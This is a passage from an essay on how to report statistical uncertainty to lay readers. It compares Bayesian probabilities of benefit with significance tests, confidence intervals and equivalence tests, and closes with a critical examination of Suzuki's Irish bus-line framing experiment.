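The most common objection is that the probability depends on a prior that someone has to choose. In the same month as Lee's article, *JAMA* published a more cautious article by Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd. Gelman (2026) reports in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* that they warn of a "loss of objectivity" if drug companies or investigators bring their own priors. He agrees that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior, but replies that analysts can also build bad models of the data, and that the remedy for both is to be open about the assumptions.

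The usual safeguard is to repeat the analysis with several priors. Taylor, Puxty and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*, mention the view that a trial is not yet conclusive if changing the prior changes the result. Efthimiou and colleagues ran this check on the 113 outcomes that the trials reported as ratios. Switching from the uninformative prior to a sceptical one reduced the number of outcomes with a probability of benefit above 90% from 23 to 20, and the number above 95% from 10 to 8.

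These small changes are less reassuring than they look because the sceptical prior was not very sceptical. It gave a 95% probability to ratios between 0.41 and 2.42, and about a one-in-eight probability that a treatment at least halves or at least doubles the risk. Treatments in trials typically change absolute risk by only a few percentage points, according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*. In a disease where half the patients relapse, halving that risk would reduce it by 25 percentage points.

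The table shows the leukaemia trial analysed with this prior and with a narrower one for someone who thinks effects larger than 20% are rare.

| Prior for the hazard ratio | Probability of any benefit | Probability of at least a 20% lower rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 96% | 75% |
| 95% between 0.41 and 2.42 | 95% | 66% |
| 95% between 0.80 and 1.25 | 81% | 8% |

Even under the most sceptical prior in the table, blinatumomab is probably better than chemotherapy. But the probability of a large benefit depends almost entirely on the prior, and a doctor told "75%" would make a very different decision from one told "8%".

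In its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that a decision can rest directly on a posterior probability if the prior accurately sums up what people knew before the trial. If the probability that a drug works is 98%, for example, the FDA can judge whether a 2% probability that it does not work is small enough. The guidance covers what companies running trials should submit to the regulator, not what patients should read.

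Noninformative priors do not meet this condition when relevant evidence already exists. For trials that use them, the FDA suggests setting the required probability so that a drug with no effect would rarely pass, typically no more than 2.5% of the time. With a flat prior and a single analysis at the end of the trial, the required probability is 97.5%, which is equivalent to the ordinary significance threshold. The leukaemia result, at 96%, would still fall short.

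The FDA says sceptical priors are an option, though they have not been standard in drug development. They might suit a new drug when several closely related drugs have failed. Whatever prior a company uses, the FDA wants it to justify the choice before the trial and show afterwards how other reasonable priors would change the results. A company that borrows information from earlier studies should also consider any evidence that counts against its drug.

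Gelman and his co-authors give two rules for using a prior: state it clearly, and make sure that "readers and reviewers" can judge how much it influenced the result. An FDA reviewer can judge that influence, but a newspaper reader usually cannot, so an expert has to choose the prior for lay readers.

*Moving Beyond Statistical Significance*, a brief from the American policy research organisation Mathematica, proposes a way to choose the prior when evaluating public programmes. Evaluators would base it on the results of earlier studies rather than on anyone's beliefs, and would report the estimate with and without it. For the bus line, the prior would be the spread of effects that previous bus lines had on traffic. This works only if enough comparable studies exist and they have not been selected for their impressive results.

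Efthimiou and colleagues use uninformative priors for illustration and write that these are rarely the best choice in practice. The 96% for blinatumomab therefore shows how the calculation works, but it may not be the right number to give a family.

### Average and personal benefit

A trial estimates a treatment's average effect across its patients, but Efthimiou and colleagues warn that people may take "a 97% probability that the drug is more effective than placebo" to mean that a particular patient has a 97% chance of benefiting, or even of having a good outcome.

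The probability that a drug helps patients on average can be very different from the probability that it will help a particular patient. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients die without a drug and 8 in 100 die with it, and that the drug harms nobody. After a large enough trial, the probability of an average benefit could be above 99%. But the drug saves 2 patients in 100, and the other 98 would have had the same outcome without it. A patient who took "99%" as a personal chance of benefit would overestimate that chance by a factor of about 50.

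"Statistically significant" is also a statement about an average, but it contains no percentage that a patient could mistake for their own chances. The Bayesian framing may therefore prevent one misreading but introduce this one. Efthimiou and colleagues sensibly recommend including and stressing the words "on average", but they did not test whether patients notice or understand them.

The problem is less severe for a policy like the bus line, where the outcome is traffic across a whole city. It comes back if the estimate is an average over many cities and a policymaker has to decide for one of them.

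### Probability without size

A treatment can have a high probability of benefit even if the benefit is very small. Efthimiou and colleagues also re-analysed 225 cancer trials with significant results. In one of these, adding the drug cetuximab to chemotherapy for advanced bowel cancer gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.88, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.00. The table compares this trial with the leukaemia trial, using Efthimiou and colleagues' probabilities.

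| Trial | Verdict | Probability of any benefit | Probability of at least a 20% lower rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blinatumomab for leukaemia | Not significant | 96% | 74% |
| Cetuximab for bowel cancer | Significant | 98% | 8% |

The two drugs have almost the same probability of any benefit, so a reader who saw only those figures would think them about equally promising. In the bowel cancer trial, median survival was 19.9 months with cetuximab and 18.6 months without it. The combination also caused more side effects, so some patients might reasonably decline it even though it is 98% likely to help.

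A probability can make a negligible effect sound promising. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) describes a hypothetical trial with 12,000 patients, a hazard ratio of 0.98 and an interval from 0.93 to 1.03. Tanboga classes the result as neutral because the interval excludes any benefit or harm large enough to matter. But the p-value is 0.48, which under a flat prior gives a 76% probability of benefit. Here a reader would be right to take "not significant" to mean "no effect worth caring about", but could be badly misled by the 76%.

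Supporters of posterior probabilities disagree about whether "does it work?" is the right question to answer. Lee and his co-authors describe the probability of benefit as an answer to "the real question of interest". Gelman, who favours Bayesian methods, criticizes them for this because he thinks the real question is how large the average effect is. Harrell, one of Lee's co-authors, had made a similar point in 2019: "Efficacy is not a hypothesis; it is a matter of degree."

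Experiments suggest that leaving out the size of an effect influences lay readers' choices. *A Practical Significance Bias in Laypeople's Evaluation of Scientific Findings* (Michal and Shah, 2024) reports two online studies with a total of 800 American adults. Participants read media reports about expensive interventions that had worked better than the alternative, then judged whether to adopt them. Some reports gave a small effect, some a large one, and some no size. *The Media Is Key To Communicating Scientific Breakthroughs*, a blog post about the research, gives the example of a costly new mathematics curriculum, with one group of students improving "more", "2% more" or "10% more" than the other.

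People who weren't shown an effect size were more likely to endorse the intervention than people who saw a small effect, and just as likely as people who saw a large one. Michal and Shah call this a practical significance bias, because readers seem to assume that an effect is large enough to matter unless told otherwise. Participants who saw the size generally took it into account. But some, including those with weaker number skills, were more likely than others to act on small effects, even after being prompted to consider whether the effect was meaningful.

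The reports in these experiments presented the effects as findings, without probabilities. "There is an 87% probability that the bus line would reduce traffic jams" would plausibly have a similar effect, since it also tells readers that there is probably a benefit but not how big it is. If so, people who read only a probability might choose the bus line partly because they imagine a large reduction. They would then be more willing to act without understanding the evidence any better.

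One remedy is to report the probability that a benefit is large enough to matter, as Efthimiou and colleagues do with their 20% threshold. This requires choosing a threshold. They took theirs from a 2014 recommendation for advanced solid tumours, and they call it largely arbitrary for other cancers. Tanboga would report separate probabilities of any benefit, meaningful benefit, near-equivalence and harm, and calculate each under at least three priors.

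Probabilities can also cover benefits and harms together. Efthimiou and colleagues re-analysed a trial of when to start blood thinners after a stroke. Starting early might prevent a second stroke but cause bleeding in the brain. They found an 81% probability that early treatment lowers the risk of another stroke by at least half a percentage point without raising the risk of bleeding by half a point or more. The calculation assumes that the uncertainties about the two outcomes are independent.

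Suzuki avoids choosing a threshold by reporting the probability that the effect exceeds each of many sizes, usually as a curve. For the two bus line estimates from earlier, both of them 8%, a flat prior gives these values:

| Reduction in traffic jams | Probability, precise estimate | Probability, noisy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 0% | 99% | 87% |
| More than 5% | 80% | 67% |
| More than 10% | 28% | 39% |
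| More than 15% | 2% | 16% |

A policymaker who needs a reduction of at least 5% to justify the cost can read off the probability of one that large. But the noisy estimate gives higher probabilities of very large reductions than the precise one, because it rules out less. Someone hoping for a big improvement might count this in favour of the bus line, when it mostly reflects a lack of data. Under the sceptical prior with a standard deviation of 7, the 39% falls to 11%.

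These fuller reports answer the objection about size, but they lose the simplicity of one sentence with one number, which was much of a probability's appeal for lay readers. Suzuki cites experiments in which people used curves like this to estimate probabilities accurately and make good decisions, in some cases under time pressure. Those experiments were about predictions, not treatment effects, and two of them indicated that such curves convey the average poorly. Suzuki therefore suggests reporting the average alongside the curve if readers need it.

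## The case for keeping frequentist results and reporting them differently

Researchers could stop "not significant" from misleading readers by reporting p-values and confidence intervals differently, without switching to Bayesian probabilities. These methods need no prior, and statisticians call them frequentist because they are based on how often something would happen over many repeated studies. Supporters of this remedy disagree about the significance threshold. Some want to abolish it, along with the word "significant", while others want to keep it because it limits how often researchers announce effects that do not exist.

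### Dropping the threshold

The abolitionists think the damage comes from labelling a p-value "not significant", because that sounds like a finding of no effect. They don't object to the p-value itself.

Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane made the best-known version of this case in their 2019 *Nature* comment, which more than 800 scientists signed. In their call for signatures, *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), they wrote that the comment focused on "so-called 'proofs of the null'", meaning claims that a non-significant result shows there is no effect. According to EASE's *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019), a summary for science editors, they proposed three changes:

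- Retire the term "statistically significant".
- Stop sorting p-values and confidence intervals into categories.
- Rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals".

An editorial in *The American Statistician* the same year also called for an end to the term (Berner and Amrhein, 2022, *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*).

"Compatibility" here means how well a hypothesis fits the data. Amrhein and Greenland (2022) explain that a large p-value signals high compatibility, provided that the test's other assumptions hold. A 95% interval then shows which effect sizes are most compatible with the data. Some advocates also convert the p-value into an S-value, −log₂ p, which is the number of fair coin tosses that would have to come up all heads to be equally surprising. For the noisy bus line estimate (an 8% reduction with a standard error of 7 points), the figures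 are:

| Hypothesis about traffic jams | p-value | S-value (heads in a row) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% worse | 0.046 | 4.5 |
| 5% worse | 0.063 | 4.0 |
| No change | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 8% better | 1 | 0 |
| 16% better | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 22% better | 0.046 | 4.5 |

If there were no change, the data would be only about as surprising as two heads in two coin tosses. The table also shows why the ends of an interval are not hard limits. A 5% worsening is inside the 95% interval and a 6% worsening is outside it, but the data count against both almost equally. *For a proper use of frequentist inferential statistics in public health* makes the same general point and adds that values near the estimate are more compatible with the data than values near the ends. A reader who checks only whether the interval contains zero is still applying the significance threshold.

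Reported this way, the bus line result might read: "Our best estimate is an 8% reduction in traffic jams, but the data are also reasonably compatible with anything from a 6% increase to a 22% reduction." It would be hard to conclude from this that the bus line does nothing. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research*, a review of dairy science, argues that attention to the range should stop researchers from claiming "no effect" when their study was too imprecise to tell. *p-Values and confidence intervals as compatibility measures* (Rovetta, Piretta and Mansournia, 2025) makes a similar case for medicine and re-examines the conclusions of published clinical papers more cautiously.

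The new vocabulary has its own problems. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (Rovetta, 2025) supports the reformers' aim but argues that "incompatible" blurs the difference between a result that is rare under a set of assumptions and one that conflicts with them. If we assume that the bus line has no effect and that estimates follow a normal curve, any estimate can occur, even a 50% reduction. Such an estimate would be rare but would not conflict with the assumptions. A conflict arises only in the real world, where nobody knows whether the assumptions are true and an analyst may decide that a rare result counts against them.

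How rare a result must be under a hypothesis before we dismiss that hypothesis depends on the stakes. Rovetta imagines a drug that is estimated to multiply the risk of a severe side effect by 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.00. A 20% increase in risk lies well outside the interval, but whether the developer should dismiss that possibility depends on how bad it would be to sell a harmful drug, compared with abandoning a safe one.

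A researcher who tells the public that the data are "incompatible" with some effect has therefore already weighed those costs for them, which is one of the complaints against "significant". "Compatible" could also mislead. The bus line data are compatible with no effect, but a lay reader could easily take this as evidence for no effect. Rovetta stresses that even a p-value of 1 does not support a hypothesis. However, he argues about what the words mean and gives no data on how readers understand them.

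### Keeping a threshold to limit false alarms

Supporters of the threshold follow Neyman and Pearson in seeing a significance test as a rule for acting under uncertainty. Harms and Lakens (2018) write in *Making 'null effects' informative* that it lets researchers act on their results "without being wrong too often in the long run".

Suppose a city tests many traffic policies in trials as noisy as the bus line study. Some of the policies do nothing, and others truly reduce traffic jams by 8%. The table compares three rules for adopting a policy, using flat-prior probabilities.

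| The city adopts a policy if | Share of useless policies it adopts | Share of useful policies it adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reduction is significant (p < 0.05) | 2.5% | 21% |
| The probability of a reduction is above 80% | 20% | 62% |
| The probability of a reduction is above 50% | 50% | 87% |

When a policy has no effect, its flat-prior probability of benefit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so one ineffective policy in five scores above 80%. A city that accepted "an 80% probability that it works" as sufficient evidence would therefore adopt eight times as many ineffective policies as a city that required statistical significance.

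It would also adopt three times as many useful ones. With 100 policies of each kind, relaxing the rule from significance to 80% would add about 18 useless policies and 41 useful ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how expensive the policies are. The error-control argument is a good reason to have some threshold when a decision follows, but it doesn't favor 0.05 in particular.

The president of the American Statistical Association (ASA) worried that readers would mistake the 2019 editorial for the association's policy and set up a task force to respond. *The ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (Benjamini, De Veaux and colleagues, 2021) calls p-values and significance tests "important tools that should not be abandoned" and says they "increase the rigor of the conclusions drawn from data" when researchers apply and interpret them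 properly.

Benjamini and colleagues write that thresholds "are helpful when actions are required". They do not defend 0.05, however, and want researchers to base any threshold on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. They add that p-values are informative by themselves and that a significant effect need not be large. Their two-page statement offers no evidence about how readers understand verdicts of significance or non-significance.

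Other statisticians would keep a significance threshold but change it. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, describe a 2018 proposal to require p < 0.005 for new discoveries. They also describe a counter-proposal to justify each threshold by the consequences of errors, the prior plausibility of the effect and the sample size. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but more non-significant results for people to misread. At 0.005, a study as noisy as the bus line study would detect a true 8% reduction only about 5% of the time.

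The stated error rate also holds only if the researchers stick to a plan they made in advance. Patra and Jha simulated studies of a treatment with no effect in which the researchers checked the data 100 times and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. Of these studies, 37.6% reported an effect, instead of 5%. Testing many outcomes also raises the error rate. If a treatment has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. Somebody who reads "significant" in a newspaper cannot tell whether the researchers did either of these things.

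None of this supports reading "not significant" as "no effect", since a city that adopted only policies with significant results would miss 79% of the useful ones. A non-significant result could be a reason for the city to wait, but it would not justify saying that the policy does nothing.

### Testing whether an effect is negligible

Researchers who want to say "this makes no real difference" can use an equivalence test. Suppose the city decides, before seeing any data, that a change in traffic jams of less than 3 percentage points either way would not matter. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

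1. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is −3 or lower.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is +3 or higher.

If both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, the researchers conclude that the effect lies between the bounds. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the bounds. They use a 90% interval because each test has a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% beyond each end.

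The table applies the procedure to the noisy bus line estimate and to an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 1.

| | Estimate 0.5, standard error 1 | Estimate 8, standard error 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test of no effect | p = 0.62 | p = 0.25 |
| Test of −3 or lower | (0.5 + 3)/1 = 3.5, p = 0.0002 | (8 + 3)/7 = 1.57, p = 0.06 |
| Test of +3 or higher | (3 − 0.5)/1 = 2.5, p = 0.006 | (3 − 8)/7 = −0.71, p = 0.76 |
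| 90% interval | −1.1 to 2.1 | −3.5 to 19.5 |
| Conclusion | Negligible | Inconclusive |

An ordinary significance test labels both results "not significant", even though the first is good evidence that the policy makes no difference large enough to matter and the second does not rule out a large benefit. With a flat prior, the probability that the true effect lies between −3 and +3 is 99% for the first estimate and 18% for the second.

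The noisy study could not have passed this equivalence test whatever it found, because its 90% interval is 23 points wide and the bounds are only 6 points apart. With 49 times as much data, the standard error would fall to 1 point, and a study of a bus line that truly had no effect would pass 82% of the time. Good evidence for "no effect" can therefore require a lot of data, and many studies that report non-significant results have too little.

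The conclusion also depends on the bounds. If the city had chosen 2 points instead of 3, the estimate of 0.5 would have narrowly failed the equivalence test, because its interval reaches 2.1. Researchers who pick the bounds after seeing the data can get the answer they want, so Harms and Lakens insist on choosing them beforehand. In their example, simulated patients with lower back pain take a meditation class or go on a waiting list, then rate their pain on a 100-millimetre line. The bounds are 9 millimetres in either direction, because earlier research found that patients start to feel "slightly better" after a change of about that size. The groups differ by 1.9 millimetres, with p = 0.10 on the ordinary test, and the equivalence test comfortably rules out a difference of 9 millimetres or more.

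An effect can be both significant and negligible. Patra and Jha imagine a reading app tested on 20,000 pupils, half of whom use it. The app raises scores by 0.03 standard deviations, with p = 0.034, but the school district had decided that a gain below 0.2 would not justify the cost. Calling the result "significant" would make the app sound worth buying, and so would reporting the 98% probability of a benefit under a flat prior. An equivalence test would show that the gain is too small to justify the cost.

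Equivalence tests are useful to lay readers mainly because they split "not significant" into "too small to matter" and "we can't tell". Someone still has to choose the bounds, just as someone has to decide what counts as worthwhile before reporting the probability of a worthwhile benefit.

### How people read confidence intervals

Both reform proposals rely on readers getting more from an interval than from a verdict. Coulson, Healey and colleagues (2010), in *Confidence intervals permit, but do not guarantee, better inference than statistical significance*, tested this on researchers. They emailed authors of articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine, and got 330 usable replies, a response rate of about 15%. Each person read about two invented trials of a new insomnia treatment:

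| Trial | Participants | Advantage over the current treatment | 95% interval | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simms | 44 | 3.61 | 0.61 to 6.61 | 0.02 |
| Collins | 36 | 2.23 | −1.41 to 5.87 | 0.22 |

The two results agree well, although only one is significant. A test of the difference between them gives p = 0.55, and combining them gives fairly strong evidence that the new treatment is better (p = 0.008). Some people saw the results reported as significance tests, and others saw them reported as intervals.

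The format made little difference. On a seven-point scale of how far the two trials agreed, people who saw intervals gave an average rating of 4.49, and people who saw tests gave 4.05. The two groups' average ratings were almost identical, at 3.42 and 3.30, on whether there was reasonable evidence that the treatment was more effective. Respondents should have given high ratings (6 or 7) to both the agreement and the evidence, but only 9% did.

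The respondents' written comments suggest a reason. The interval versions never mentioned significance, but many respondents did, for example by noting that one interval included zero. Coulson and colleagues could classify 112 of the comments on intervals. Of the 55 people who mentioned significance, 33 (60%) described the trials as conflicting or different, compared with 3 (5%) of the 57 who did not mention it.

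This large gap does not prove that thinking about significance caused the misreading. People who already saw a conflict may have cited significance to explain it. The researchers also devised the classification after seeing the replies, and mentioning significance had only a weak correlation (−0.22) with the numerical ratings of agreement. In a follow-up, they asked 50 Australian academic psychologists to explain each rating and found a similar pattern. The psychologists rated the trials as agreeing in 2 of the 26 cases where their explanation stressed significance, and in 48 of the 61 where it stressed the intervals.

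*The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*, a review of articles in a veterinary journal, also found this habit in 61% of the discussion sections that reported intervals, which treated at least some of them as significance tests. Intervals might serve lay readers better than they serve researchers because most lay readers have never learned this habit, though most have also never learned what an interval is.

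In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that confidence intervals reduced some misreadings but error rates stayed high. Coulson and colleagues cite one of those studies, Fidler and Loftus's 2009 study of Australian undergraduates, as evidence that intervals can lead to better interpretations than significance tests in some situations. But the review left out studies of lay people, and students may read statistics differently from the public.

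Intervals can also make an effect look too impressive. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked American adults recruited online to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". An ordinary boulder slides 100 metres on average. Players could rent a special boulder that averages 104 metres. Individual slides vary a lot, so the special boulder wins only 57% of the time.

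Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages. With 1,000 slides of each boulder, these intervals extended only about a metre either side of the average and did not overlap. Other participants saw 95% prediction intervals, which show where individual slides would land. For the ordinary boulder, the prediction interval ran from about 70 to 130 metres.

| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct answer |
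| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Average price offered for the special boulder | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

For a player who neither seeks nor avoids risk, the correct price is the amount the boulder adds to expected winnings, 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5. Both groups were too optimistic, but the people who saw confidence intervals were much more so. They seem to have assumed that because the average was known precisely, the result of a single slide was predictable. When the caption described both kinds of interval, the gap in price narrowed, but only to 72 versus 54.

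In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues also tested a special boulder that averaged 116 metres and won 76% of the time, 19 points more than the first boulder. Estimates of the chance of winning rose by only 3 points among people who saw confidence intervals, most of whom already thought they were very likely to win. Estimates rose by 10 points among people who saw prediction intervals or animations of individual slides.

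Participants in these experiments answered questions about a single person's outcome, which is what matters to a patient choosing a drug. A policymaker deciding on a bus line cares more about the average effect, for which a confidence interval is appropriate. The experiments also used an effect clearly different from zero, so they do not show how lay people read an interval that includes zero.

### Bayes factors mistaken for probabilities

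Defenders of frequentist reports can also point out that people misread Bayesian results. *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor* (Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro, 2022) examined 73 psychology articles that used Bayes factors. In 13 of them (18%), the authors treated the Bayes factor as posterior odds. One article, for example, reported a Bayes factor of 5.88 in favour of the null hypothesis and concluded that the null hypothesis was about six times more likely than the alternative. That follows only if the two hypotheses were equally likely before the study.

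Sixteen articles also drew conclusions from Bayes factors too close to 1 to favour either side. One concluded from a Bayes factor of 1.17 that two sets of responses had "no association". Researchers evidently still confuse a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect when they replace p-values with Bayes factors.

Wong and colleagues then surveyed 108 researchers, many of whom had written articles about Bayes factors or used them in their work. They described a drug trial with a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of an effect and asked whether an effect was therefore 20 times more probable than no effect. Of the 108, 48 (44%) agreed, including 22 of the 35 psychology researchers and 23 of the 57 experts in methodology or statistics. The correct probability depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand:

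| Probability of an effect before the trial | Probability after a Bayes factor of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |

Some of the 48 may have assumed even odds without saying so, which would make their answer correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but say researchers need to justify such an assumption. Fewer than one in five of the people they invited completed the survey, so the percentages may not hold for researchers in general.

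These findings are a stronger argument against reporting Bayes factors to lay readers than against reporting posterior probabilities. The error is forgetting the prior odds. When a report gives "an 87% probability that the bus line would reduce traffic jams", the analyst has already combined the prior with the data, so readers don't have to remember to do it. The figure still depends on the prior.

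The survey could even support reporting posterior probabilities. Wong and colleagues suggest that researchers may misread Bayes factors in this way because they actually want posterior odds. But the survey didn't ask anyone to interpret a posterior probability, so it isn't evidence of whether people would understand one correctly.

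## The Irish bus-line experiment

Suzuki, a political scientist at University College Dublin, compared the two framings by asking members of the Irish public to make a decision after reading one of them. The online survey ran from 20 August to 1 September 2020. Suzuki had preregistered the design by publicly recording the plan before collecting any data. The analysis covers 517 adult Irish citizens from a survey company's panel who passed attention checks. Of these, 45% had a university degree and 48% had studied or used statistics. The sample did not match the population exactly. For example, women made up 67% of the youngest age group and 31% of the oldest.

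### What the respondents read

Respondents imagined they were policymakers who had received a research report about a new bus line. The line would cost an extra 1% of current spending on public transport, and "could reduce traffic jams by between 1%–15%". They also read that the line might have no effect or make traffic jams worse.

Suzuki then randomly assigned each person to one of four statements about the uncertainty of this estimate:

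| | Precise estimate | Noisy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significance framing | "statistically significant", with a p-value of 2% | "NOT statistically significant", with a p-value of 25% |
| Bayesian framing | "correct with a probability of 95%" | "correct with a probability of 68%" |

Finally, respondents answered yes or no to whether they would introduce the bus line.

Suzuki first chose the two probabilities for the range from 1% to 15%. One is 95%, the conventional level for an interval, and the other is 68%, an arbitrary figure well below it. The p-values come from the two normal curves that match these probabilities, both centred on 8%, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 7.

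### What they chose

| Statement | Would introduce the bus line | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant, p = 2% | 101 of 123 | 82% |
| Not significant, p = 25% | 48 of 122 | 39% |
| 95% probability | 116 of 128 | 91% |
| 68% probability | 120 of 144 | 83% |

Support for the bus line was 43 percentage points lower with the noisy estimate than with the precise one under the significance framing, but only 7 points lower under the Bayesian framing. These gaps differ by 35 points, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval from 22 to 49.

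Comparing the falls in support is better than comparing only the two noisy groups, which differ by 44 points, because some people may dislike any report that contains a p-value, whether or not the result is significant. Even for the precise estimate, support was 9 points lower under the significance framing. Suzuki calls this gap puzzling and says it could be due to chance. Subtracting those 9 points from the 44 leaves the same 35-point difference.

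Percentages close to 100% have little room to change, which could make two falls look more different than they are. Odds partly avoid this problem. The odds of a "yes" (the number of people who said yes divided by the number who said no) were 7.1 times as high for the precise estimate as for the noisy one under the significance framing, and 1.9 times as high under the Bayesian framing. The first ratio is 3.7 times the second (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.4). The framings still differ on this scale, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

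### The statistical model

Suzuki analysed the answers with Bayesian logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log odds of "yes" = β₀ + β₁L + β₂B + β₃LB.

Here L is 1 for the precise estimate and 0 for the noisy one, and B is 1 for the Bayesian framing and 0 for the significance framing. β₀ is the log odds for people who read "NOT statistically significant". β₁ is the change in log odds when the result is significant instead, and β₂ is the change when people read "68%" instead. β₃ allows the effect of precision to differ between the framings. Because the model has four coefficients for four groups, it can match the observed shares exactly unless the priors shift the estimates. Suzuki also adjusted for gender, age, education and experience of statistics, and got much the same results.

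One set of priors was weak. Each of the three coefficients after β₀ had a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, wide enough to let the odds change by a factor of more than 100. With these priors, the two falls almost certainly differed by at least 15 points.

The other set came from Suzuki's guesses before the survey, which used Irish census data on commuting. About 76% of commuters travelled by bus, car, van or lorry, and so had a direct interest in reducing traffic jams. Suzuki expected about that share of respondents to support the bus line if they read that the result was significant, and 72% if they read "95%". For "68%", Suzuki guessed 38%, assuming that half of those with a direct interest would accept the risk. For "not significant", the guess was 7%, the share of commuters who travelled by bus.

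With these informative priors, the difference was almost certainly at least 40 points. That is more than the 35 points in the raw counts or the roughly 35 points implied by the guesses, because the model combines the priors and the data on the log-odds scale, where they disagreed. Going from 7% support to 76% multiplies the odds by 42, while the observed factor was 7. Suzuki set tight priors on the changes between groups and a loose one on the starting level, so the model's estimate of this factor moved a long way towards 42.

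By a rough calculation, the most probable values under this model are 32% support for the non-significant result and 91% for the significant one, compared with the 39% and 82% of respondents who said yes. This makes the difference between the falls about 50 points. The weak priors summarize the responses better.

### Education and statistical training

Suzuki also found modest evidence that the difference between the falls was larger among women, people aged 45 or over, and people with a university degree. Suzuki suggests that these respondents may have been more averse to risk. But a 68% probability also involves risk, so risk aversion alone would not explain why the significance framing affected them more.

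There was very weak evidence that people who had never studied or used statistics reacted more strongly than those who had. In an earlier experiment by Blakeley McShane and David Gal, however, untrained students did not react to the 0.05 threshold on average. Suzuki points out that those students received no explanation of p-values, while the Irish respondents had just read about the threshold. If that explains the difference, the main result also depends heavily on how the scenario was worded.

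None of these comparisons was preregistered, and the sample is small for them. If two subgroups each contain half the respondents, the gap between their results has a standard error of about 14 points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be noise.

### From the choices to "no effect"

Suzuki concludes that people who read "not significant" were prone to take it as evidence that the bus line had no effect. The argument has five steps:

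1. For each estimate, the p-value and the probability come from the same normal distribution.
2. People who see uncertainty as a matter of degree should therefore react similarly to both, and the two falls should be about equal.
3. The falls were very different, so one framing made the degrees harder to see.
4. It was the significance framing, because people generally understand numerical probabilities well.
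5. What went wrong was that people took "not significant" to mean "no effect".

Because assignment was random and the four groups received the same cost and the same range of effects, the uncertainty statements are the most likely cause of the different choices. It is much less clear whether those choices reflect a misreading.

### What the 68% referred to

The p-value of 25% and the probability of 68% come from the same curve but measure different things. The 68% covers only reductions between 1% and 15%, while the probability of any reduction is 87% with a flat prior.

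Respondents could not have known this from the phrase "the estimate is correct". Many probably took 68% as the chance that the bus line would work at all. That figure is too low, yet 83% of the group still supported the line. Presumably at least as many would have supported it if they had read "87%", so the mismatch makes the 35-point difference harder to explain away.

Suzuki considers a related objection. Some respondents, especially those with statistical training, might have calculated the probability that the reduction is at least 1%, which is 97.5% for the precise estimate and 84% for the noisy one, or might have halved the p-values to 1% and 12.5%. Suzuki replies that random assignment should put equal proportions of such people in every group, and that the analysis compares falls rather than levels.

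This reply is not quite sufficient, because the recalculation affects the two framings differently. Under the Bayesian framing, it narrows the gap between the two probabilities from 27 points to 13.5, which gives people less reason to change their minds. Under the significance-test framing, a p-value of 12.5% is still above 5%, so the result remains non-significant. People who recalculated could therefore have reduced the fall under the Bayesian framing without affecting the other framing, though probably too few respondents did this arithmetic to matter much.

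Respondents given the significance framing read that the result was "NOT statistically significant", but the range they saw, 1% to 15%, seemed to contradict this. Researchers usually report 95% intervals, and a 95% interval that excludes zero would make the result significant. The range made sense only as a 68% interval, and nothing in their version of the scenario indicated that. Someone with statistical training might have decided that the report was unreliable and refused to act on it for that reason.

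### A rule for one group only

Before they saw the result, respondents in the significance groups read that researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 5% as "statistically significant" and conclude that there is "evidence for the expected effect". They read nothing else about p-values except their range, 0% to 100%. Respondents in the Bayesian groups read that "a greater value means greater plausibility" and were given no cut-off.

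The significance groups had a rule for sorting results into two categories, while the Bayesian groups had a sliding scale, so it is not surprising that the significance groups' choices depended more on the category. Someone who had never heard of a p-value could judge 25% only by comparing it with the 5% limit. Because 25% is five times that limit, the result looks like a clear failure, even though the estimate still favours the bus line.

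The respondents could also have followed the rule without making any mistake. By the convention they had just read, a p-value of 25% does not justify concluding that there is evidence for the expected effect. A cautious policymaker might therefore decline to spend public money on the bus line while still thinking that it could well work. A "no" could mean either that a respondent saw too little evidence of an effect or that they believed there was none.

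The wording also differed in tone. The non-significant result included "NOT" in capital letters, while the 68% version used the word "correct". Saying that the estimate was "NOT correct with a probability of 32%" would have given the same information as the 68% version, but might well have discouraged more people.

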